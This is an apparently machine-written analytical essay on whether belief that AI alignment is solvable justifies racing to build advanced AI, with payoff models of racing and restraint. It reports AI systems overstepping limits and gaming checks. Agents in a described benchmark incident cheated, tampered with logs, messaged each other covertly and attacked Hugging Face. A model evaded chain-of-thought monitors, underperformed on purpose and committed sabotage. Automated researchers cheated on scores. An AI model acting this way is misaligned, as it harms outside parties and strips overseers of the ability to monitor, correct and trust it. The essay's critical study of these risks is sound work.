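# Belief that alignment is solvable as a reason to race to build safe AI first

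## Why a shared danger may lead rivals to race

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that equals or exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. The usual names for it are artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a system at about the human level, and superintelligence, for one far above it; "advanced AI" will do for both. Many of the people building it think it could end in catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*

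Some people see the technology's danger as a reason to build it rather than hold back. They think a careful enough developer can make it safe, and that such a developer should build it before anyone else does. This build-first argument depends on a belief about engineering at least as much as on any belief about China or rival companies.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are, which is much of what makes it difficult. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a vast number of numerical settings until its outputs score well on some measure, but a good score is weak evidence about what the system will do in a situation that the training never covered. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) complains that most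 alignment work on language models (the systems behind chatbots) has trained them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. "Want" need not imply an inner life. Tegmark argues that a person being chased by a heat-seeking missile does not much care whether the missile is conscious.

Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The incidents of 2026 were less serious, because developers could still shut the systems down, but the developers had failed to keep them within their instructions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents including one in which an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model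 Claude had broken into three organisations.

### The common-enemy hypothesis

If loss of control is as bad as people worried about it think, it is bad for everybody, because neither Washington nor Beijing could control the system. The common-enemy hypothesis is that this shared danger would push rival states toward restraint.

The idea that a common threat can unite rivals is old. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's quarrels would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet. The precedent American commentators cite is Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which produced a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), a column in the Oman Observer, presented that meeting as a model for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, with spreading global disorder as the common foe in place of the Soviet Union.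 On AI, Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, treats misaligned systems as a reason for the two countries to assess risks jointly even while they compete. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, appeals to national interest, arguing that if an American race to AGI has some probability of killing all of humanity, including all Americans, limits agreed with other countries might serve the United States better.

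All this could be right. The trouble is with the precedent. Neither Nixon nor Mao was building the Soviet Union.

### How AI differs from an asteroid

Suppose two rival governments learn that an asteroid is heading for Earth. It is coming regardless of what either wants, and neither can own it or gain anything by reaching it first. Both can check its orbit with their own telescopes. Their main disagreement would be over who pays for the rocket to deflect it.

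AI threatens the two sides only if somebody builds it. In one respect that makes the danger easier to escape than an asteroid, since everyone could simply leave it unbuilt. But each side may expect to control what it builds, and advanced AI under control would be enormously valuable medically, commercially and militarily. The risk is also harder to calculate than an asteroid's orbit. Well-informed people disagree about whether a given developer could keep control, and they may go on disagreeing until somebody builds a system that settles the matter. So a person who fears AI can try either to stop everyone from building it or to make sure the right people build it.

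Greater fear of the danger does not reliably make rivals hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes a system able to overcome the armed forces of great powers, and that such a system would threaten its maker's existence if the maker lost control of it. The paper takes this as a reason not to race. But the same premise can encourage racing, because anyone who explains how terrible an uncontrolled system would be is also explaining how powerful a controlled one would make its owner.

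A reader who replied to Tegmark's post considered how people might react if they expect to study a dangerous system safely inside a closed laboratory. They would want their own copy, if only to learn how worried to be about an enemy's. The reader wrote that the more dangerous these people think AI is, the more they will spend on racing, unless they are also convinced that it would escape the laboratory.

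The leaders in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, reason in much the same way. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage in which they ask what happens if some AIs "go rogue" and whether two countries could halt research together. They carry on because they expect to lose catastrophically to China if they don't. The passage is evidence only of how people in the field imagine such a decision, not of how a real government would make it.

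### The build-first argument in six premises

In the voice of someone who makes it, the full argument runs:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. A careful developer can align it.
4. We are more careful than our rivals.
5. Being first lets us protect everyone from unsafe systems that others build later.
6. Racing does not cost more safety than it buys.

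Therefore we should build it first. "We" can be a company or a country, and "racing" means developing AI faster than one otherwise would in order to be ahead of a rival. People rarely state all six. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to stating three in one sentence of November 2026, which WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes: stopping is infeasible, authoritarian states must not build AI first, and building it safely is possible. (He was announcing a delay at the time, so the sentence should not pass for a call to speed up.)

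Carefulness matters because of the danger in premise 1, and premise 2 rules out leaving AI unbuilt. Tegmark has described a camp within the AI safety community whose members think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it. He rejects the claim of inevitability. In his replies to readers of *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has any interest in letting a domestic company build something that would remove it from power, so each would forbid such a project at home with or without a treaty. One reader objected that some leaders would risk losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over.

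Both are guessing what the rival thinks of premise 3. A government that was certain nobody could control advanced AI would have little reason to build it. The claim that someone will build it is therefore partly a forecast that someone will believe it can be aligned, and that forecast could fail if beliefs changed.

Premise 4 is a comparison, so it cannot be true of both sides, though both can believe it. The belief also affects people inside AI companies. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because "less conscientious people" would replace any company that stopped, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The premise is only about how careful developers are, and a government could employ careful engineers and still be a tyranny. In the interview that NDTV reported,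 Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge. That phrase could include both careless and oppressive people, but only carelessness is relevant to premise 4.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Building a safe system does not prevent someone else from finishing an unsafe one a year later. Coming first helps the rest of the world only if the winner can use its lead to reduce that danger, such as by repairing the security holes that a rogue system would exploit, detecting dangerous projects elsewhere, or pressing their owners to stop. In an earlier proposal by Amodei, which Tegmark quotes at length, a coalition of democracies uses military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot.

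Premise 6 concerns the dangers of racing. A side that hurries has less time for testing and may provoke its rival to hurry too. Tegmark thinks that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners. Someone could accept every other premise and still reject the conclusion because of these dangers.

### What follows from the belief in alignment, and what does not

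If premise 3 is false and nobody, however careful, can align advanced AI, it does not matter whether the most careful developer finishes first. The winner would lose control of its system and could not use it to protect anyone. Rivals would then have no reason to race, even if somebody will build advanced AI anyway. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both lose massively if either finishes. He adds that Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argues for an American lead, accept the danger of an AI takeover and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control."

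Others locate the disagreement in the same place. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that a reader who is, like Aschenbrenner, very confident of a breakthrough in control may reject its case for cooperation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei has to believe care and competence can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz says explicitly that this strategy aims to set an example that competitors will copy, rather than to finish a safe system before others finish an unsafe one. It therefore differs slightly from the build-first argument, but it still depends on premise 3.

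Ruling out any solution to alignment is a strong step, and most doubters would instead give it a low probability. That still leaves a small reason to be first. One of Tegmark's readers argued that if the United States were convinced that China would race regardless, it might rationally race even if an AI takeover was highly likely. Whether it should race would depend on how bad a Chinese success looked compared with a takeover.

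Premise 3 alone does not lead to the conclusion, though. A developer who is sure of being able to align advanced AI with enough work, and who has no competitor within ten years, would take the ten years. If there were a competitor who was just as careful, the developer would still have no safety reason to beat that competitor.

Amodei's position shows that believing alignment is solvable need not lead to haste. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of builders and governments, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw. A builder could take that as a reason to hurry, believing that it would choose well and so should be the one to build AI, or as a reason to be patient, because choosing well takes time. In September, Amodei had at least partly favored patience. The Associated Press quotes him as believing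 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if that fails and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The solvability belief is that a sufficiently careful developer can align advanced AI in the time available. Lifland disputes that the available time is enough, so he treats the hope of solving alignment as a reason to get more time.

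### Two other arguments for winning

"We must win" is also where two quite different lines of thought end up.

One view is that AI is not especially dangerous, and that the race resembles earlier ones over aircraft or computer chips. Tegmark says that the people he hears bring up China usually dismiss the risk of extinction too. They see no shared danger, and no special claim for the careful developer to go first.

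The other argument for racing is about power over rivals. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is an example. Katzke and Futerman reconstruct a strict version, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so that rivals, including nuclear powers, could no longer defend themselves or deter attack. This would require a jump in capability too sudden for followers to keep pace. The argument also assumes that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first, so none could tolerate a rival getting there before it. A standard objection, which appears in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, is that the argument neglects the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another.

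Nothing in the power argument mentions alignment, but it tacitly relies on it. One of Tegmark's readers set out the relation as a product of probabilities, which in slightly plainer words is:

P(permanent authoritarian rule) = P(permanent authoritarian rule, given that people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

The formula assumes that an AI out of control leaves no human dictator in charge. If, to use made-up numbers, permanent tyranny is 80 per cent likely once people have AI under control, but they have only a 10 per cent chance of controlling it, the chance of tyranny is 8 per cent and the chance of losing control is 90 per cent. The power argument, which treats a rival's AI empire as the greatest danger, therefore also depends on believing that the rival's engineers could align their AI, though the people who use the argument seldom say so.

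Speakers mix these arguments freely, sometimes within a sentence. One way to separate them is to ask what news would change the speaker's mind. Someone who holds the build-first argument should be satisfied to learn that the rival had become just as careful. The same news wouldn't reassure someone who cares about who ends up dominant, and it would puzzle someone who saw no danger to begin with.

In its simplest form, the common-enemy hypothesis is that rivals will hold back once they think nobody can control advanced AI. That belief may not be necessary, since governments that expect to solve alignment might still agree to slow down if their rivals do too. Amodei and Lifland both favour slowing down without thinking the problem hopeless, though neither leads a government. The belief may not be sufficient either, since a government convinced that nobody can control advanced AI might still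 be unable to tell whether its rival agrees.

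## What it means to believe that alignment is solvable

Amodei and Lifland both think alignment needs more time, but they disagree about how much. The amount matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to race.

Believing that alignment is solvable can mean believing that people would eventually find a method that works, or that we can find one by the time we need it. The build-first argument requires the second, stronger belief. Suppose a careful developer needs N years of work to align a system of a certain capability, and somebody will build such a system A years from now. Alignment is solvable in principle if N is finite, but the build-first argument requires N to be no larger than A.

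People who argue about whether alignment is solvable may have any of four beliefs in mind:

| Belief | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Anyone can align advanced AI | Rivals share little danger, whoever finishes first |
| Only a careful developer can, and it has enough time | The careful developer has a reason to be first |
| It takes more time than a race allows | Everyone has a reason to slow down together |
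| Nobody can with foreseeable methods | Nobody has a reason to be first |

A person can move between rows without learning anything new about alignment. If N is five years, a careful developer who expects a careless rival to finish in eight has a reason to try to finish first. If the developer then learns that the rival will finish in three, it has a reason to seek a joint delay, even though its estimate of N hasn't changed. Since nobody knows N, a sensible person will spread some confidence over several rows.

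### Who holds these beliefs

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described much the same range of scenarios without committing to one. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques were largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Catastrophic accidents would then be unlikely, although misuse and shifts in international power would remain concerns. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was plausible, and avoiding it would take a substantial scientific effort that could succeed "with enough focused work". In the pessimistic scenarios, people could not dictate values to a system broadly more intelligent than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also allowed for a "near-pessimistic" case, which might call for halting AI progress while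 safety research continued.

Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, where a careful developer has something to contribute. But "enough focused work" does not specify how long the work would take. The scenarios are defined by how hard the problem is, separately from how much time rivals would leave for solving it. An intermediate scenario could therefore favour going first or slowing down. Aschenbrenner was more definite in 2024 because he expected the leading side to keep control.

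Some researchers seem to expect that ordinary engineering will be enough to solve alignment. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, was 5 to 10 per cent. The survey doesn't directly measure belief that alignment is solvable, since a researcher who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive might give the same answer. But it suggests that many people in the field think things will probably turn out all right without an exceptional developer.

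The heads of both leading American AI companies believe that alignment needs more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth the extra time because they can go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from.

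Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar position that month in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. His strongest argument for speed was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure against dangerous AI, but he did not think this excused recklessness.

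Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think nobody can align a superintelligence with the methods now in sight. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the book's website, they say that humanity can't get any particular goals into an AI, so it is pointless for now to argue about whose goals to choose. They describe superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They warn that if people falsely believe its first builder gets to decide what to do with it, the result will be a suicide race. But they don't call the problem permanently insoluble, and they discuss which goals people should give a superintelligence if its makers someday learn how to aim one. They could accept that alignment is solvable in principle and still want everyone to stop building superintelligence.

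It is harder to tell whether Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, believes alignment is solvable. In a September post that Smith reproduces, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that it wasn't clear the company was heading toward one. The lack of a plan could mean that researchers need more time or that the problem has no solution.

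### Is the risk a choice or a gamble?

Amodei's confidence in careful developers rests on his claim that the risks of AI are not fixed. In his November essay, he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

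He is surely right that choices matter. But the claim that care reduces the risk is weaker than the claim that enough care makes it small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless development ends in loss of control 90 per cent of the time, and that the most careful development possible in a race ends that way 60 per cent of the time. Care would then remove a third of the danger, but it would still be mad to go ahead with a 60 per cent chance of losing control.

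So Amodei needs a further reason to think that the risk at the careful end of the range is close to zero, including for systems far beyond today's. He says he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but this states his position more than it argues for it. The natural argument is that care works in other kinds of engineering. Engineers can build safe bridges partly because earlier bridges fell down and somebody found out why. Care would work on superintelligence in the same way if developers could notice its failures and survive them for long enough to learn. People who compare AI to a throw of the dice tend to doubt that. They can accept that skill is relevant and still think that nobody has a chance to practise on the system that matters.

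### The Hugging Face incident

An unusually well-documented failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym. This benchmark measures whether an AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

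*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next. The makers of the benchmark had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw in question didn't allow an attack. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for other agents by creating folders in a shared internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

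They didn't need to, even to cheat. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, says in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a universal cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put that check in place, but the agents spent days trying to get past it. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with weaker versions, and to tamper with their own logs. Some deliberately ended their runs, risking failure on their own tasks, to set off traps that would tell the others how the scorer worked.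 The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks, and the most common reason they gave for joining was to learn more about the scorer.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators found faked tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all on a small scale. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators' remit did not include assessing the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

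The incident counts heavily against the belief that anyone can align advanced AI with the techniques already in use. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way. Pachocki points out that the agents did not manipulate people into giving them access, but that they broke other boundaries that training in different settings should have taught them to respect. They had learned some of the rules but did not reliably apply the values behind them.

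It is much weaker evidence that nobody can align advanced AI. Impossible tasks and a shared software store were ordinary mistakes that a more careful developer might have caught. Catching them would have removed the agents' opportunity but not their readiness to use it, which is what worries Amodei. He thinks a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he fears that within six to twelve months one could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast, not a measured result. Claude's less serious break-ins showed that a developer that presents itself as careful had not avoided the problem either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

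### Can AI do the alignment work?

If AI systems could do alignment research, N might fall from years to months. Some of the best evidence that alignment is solvable comes from a study Anthropic released in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, and exploiting loopholes in a goal, and chose an open model that exhibited each one. The models were tiny by current standards, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

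Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit it for scoring. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions. The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

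closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. On deception, the agents averaged 85 per cent, while the methods that six experienced researchers proposed averaged 20 per cent. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

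The comparison with people makes the AI agents look better than they are. The 28 human participants, who covered seven of the ten failures, had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check that methods had not damaged a model's general abilities was also fairly loose. It would reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a lucky score.

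A further experiment came closer to the situation that matters, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This is impressive, but the stronger model was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

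All of this depends on having a benchmark. An automated researcher can't improve a score nobody knows how to measure, and the most worrying failures in a much more capable system may be new or very rare. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automation also shortens A as well as N. Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mostly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

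### Better behaviour that is harder to check

The companies' own safety documents describe models that behave better than their predecessors, as someone who believes alignment is solvable would hope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also better at staying within what people had authorised it to do.

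In the same document, OpenAI says that Astra has become harder to monitor. Current models do much of their reasoning in a chain of thought, text they produce before answering, which developers read for signs of bad intent. Astra has more control over this text than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it gave the model that instruction. Still, the AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting in its fuller account that it would probably fail to catch Astra if it underperformed covertly.

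The number of flags could have halved because Astra misbehaves half as often, or partly because it hides misbehaviour better. The first explanation may well be the main one, since OpenAI changed the model's training to improve its alignment, but the flags alone can't show how much each explanation contributes. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and treats some of Astra's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign.

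Anthropic's verdicts raise a related difficulty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". According to *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. A separate review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, examined the evidence behind a "very low" rating for that earlier model. It found some verdicts more confident than the methods could support, but no proof that the model was unsafe. Such ratings apply only to one model at one level of ability, so Anthropic could be right that Opus 5 is safe to release even if Hubinger is right that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

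### From present models to much stronger ones

Good results become less informative as models become better at producing them. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a model is aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass should raise confidence that the model is aligned from 50 per cent to about 77. If a cleverer misaligned model would pass 90 per cent of the time, the same pass should raise confidence only to about 52. (The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence.)

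Pachocki sees generalisation as the central difficulty, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training did not cover. He describes two main methods. Developers can reward aligned behaviour directly, which works well on average but depends on whether training covered the right situations. They can also steer a model toward the well-behaved characters and ideas in the text it learned from, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. As AI improves, it will face less familiar situations and harder goals, so both weaknesses should matter more.

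Another question is who can check an AI system's work. In 2023, Anthropic compared this problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Nearly all the evidence about alignment so far comes from systems whose work can still be checked in most respects by people or by other AI systems that people trust.

Researchers can still learn a good deal about stronger models from present ones. They can find kinds of failure that nobody would have thought to test for, and see which remedies still work when models get modestly larger. Failure on an easy case is also fairly good evidence about harder ones, since a method that cannot keep today's agents within their instructions is unlikely to work on a superintelligence without major changes. Success on an easy case is weaker evidence. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios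 might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

That warning is a problem for pessimists too. If alignment would look equally successful in either kind of world, good results neither refute nor support their view. Their case has to rest on an argument about why the methods will fail later, and nobody yet has a theory of generalisation good enough to confirm or refute it.

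Pachocki thinks that people are unlikely to develop a theory that could show whether to trust an AI system soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, extra time has limited value unless somebody uses part of it to build stronger systems. People would then have to rely on those systems for safety research before they had that theory. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers how this could go wrong if the automated researcher is scheming (pretending to be aligned while it pursues other aims). Such a researcher could easily produce work that looked good to people who could not check it.

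## How the belief changes the choice between racing and restraint

Nobody yet knows how likely a careful developer is to keep control of advanced AI, so a government deciding whether to build it has to guess. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show how much depends on that guess.

### Two states and one risk

Two rival states each choose whether to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that builds first and keeps control gains G, and its rival loses D. If the builder loses control, both states lose L. The chance that the builder loses control is q, and someone who believes a careful developer can align advanced AI assigns that developer a low q. The model treats q as fixed, although haste may well raise it. In this example, G is 2, D is 5 and L is 10, so losing control is twice as bad as defeat.

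If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)G − qL. This is positive only when q is below G/(G + L), which is 2/12 here, or about 17 per cent. A state that puts q at 10 per cent expects +0.8 from building, so it builds even without a competitor. A state that puts q at 30 per cent expects −1.6, so it doesn't build.

If the rival is certain to build, holding back no longer brings 0. It brings whatever comes of the rival's attempt. When both sides have the same q, the gain from being first instead of second is

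[(1 − q)G − qL] − [−(1 − q)D − qL] = (1 − q)(G + D)

L cancels out and doesn't affect the choice, because a catastrophe is equally bad for a state whoever causes it and, here, equally likely whoever builds. The gain from being first shrinks as control becomes less likely, from 4.9 when q is 30 per cent to 0.7 when q is 90 per cent, and reaches zero only at q = 1. The gain is larger if the rival is more careless. If a state has a q of 30 per cent and its rival has a q of 50 per cent, the state's expected payoff is −1.6 from its own attempt and −7.5 from the rival's, so the gain is 5.9.

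This is a problem for the common-enemy hypothesis. Warnings about extinction raise L, which lowers the 17 per cent threshold and makes restraint more attractive to a state that expects its rival to hold back too. But they don't change the incentives of a state that is sure its rival will build and thinks both face the same risk.

When the two sides differ in carefulness, the gain from being first splits neatly in two:

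(1 − rival's q)(G + D) + (rival's q − own q)(G + L)

The G + D term is the value of beating a rival that would have kept control, which is the subject of the power argument. The G + L term is the value of having a more careful builder, which is the subject of the build-first argument. For the state with a 30 per cent risk of losing control, facing a rival with a 50 per cent risk, the power term is 3.5 and the carefulness term is 2.4. The power term would be zero for a developer that only wanted somebody to build AI safely.

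With D at 5, however, power can easily outweigh carefulness. A state with a 60 per cent chance of losing control would still rather win the race than lose it to a rival with a 10 per cent chance. Its leaders might well describe themselves as the careful developer, but carefulness would not be the reason for their choice.

### When restraint is stable

Rivals are rarely certain of each other. Suppose that if both build, each is equally likely to finish first. One state's expected scores are then as follows, with 0 in every case if neither builds:

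| q for both states | Only this state builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | −5.5 | −2.35 |
| 30% | −1.6 | −6.5 | −4.05 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At 10 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back to the −2.35 they end up with. At 30 per cent, they are in a stag hunt, in which each wants to do what the other does and both would prefer that they both hold back. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 60 per cent confident that its rival will. At 100 per cent, neither state ever benefits from building.

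*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, uses the same kind of payoffs and reaches the same threshold. It replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that restraint could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". By the post's arithmetic, the chance has to be at least 50 per cent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. How bad it is to lose to a rival does not change the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs before it will hold back.

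What makes the difference between the two games is the score of a state that builds alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state scores 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. After describing the dangers of a race, they cut the score for racing together from 2 to 1. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and the ranking hasn't changed, so on this point alone a state should still race. To change the game they would have to bring the 4 below 3, which means convincing a state that its own AI is dangerous even without competition. (They have other objections too, including that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.)

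*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which one state may start ahead of the other. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which costs it speed. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it plots. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Above that, each will pause if the other does, and above about 8.9 times each will pause regardless. When one state has a head start, the front-runner may pause while the laggard races.

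In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and if it wins, it never loses control of its AI. They in effect assume that enough care solves alignment, yet they find that self-interested states may still pause. The danger of racing is reason enough for these states to pause, even if they don't think AI is uncontrollable.

### The example in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but they give an example in which a rational state would build superintelligence. The United States is on the verge of building it and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman treat these outcomes as equally bad in the example. Building therefore carries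 a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so the United States builds despite the risk to humanity's survival.

If the United States could verify that China was not building, holding back would carry almost no risk, while building would still carry a 10 per cent risk, so the choice would reverse. Verification wouldn't need to be perfect, as long as it brought the risk of holding back from 20 per cent to below 10. Katzke and Futerman can therefore think both that racing is rational when states suspect each other and that states would prefer to avoid a race.

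The reversal depends on winning having little appeal in itself. Katzke and Futerman can reasonably assume this, because the states they describe want security rather than dominance. But if winning is worth 2 and the worst outcome −10, a state with a 90 per cent chance of control expects +0.8 from building, so it will build even if its rival has verifiably stopped. At that level of confidence, restraint is better only if the worst outcome is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

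The example also depends on counting defeat and loss of control as equally bad, which the physicist Arthur Compton would not have done. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Suppose China would be as likely as the United States to lose control of what it built. Its 20 per cent chance of building then divides into a 2 per cent chance of lost control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. If loss of control is k times as bad as dominance, the expected harm is 10k from building and 2k + 18 from holding back. Building is the more harmful choice when k is above 2.25, so anyone who thinks loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance should hold back.

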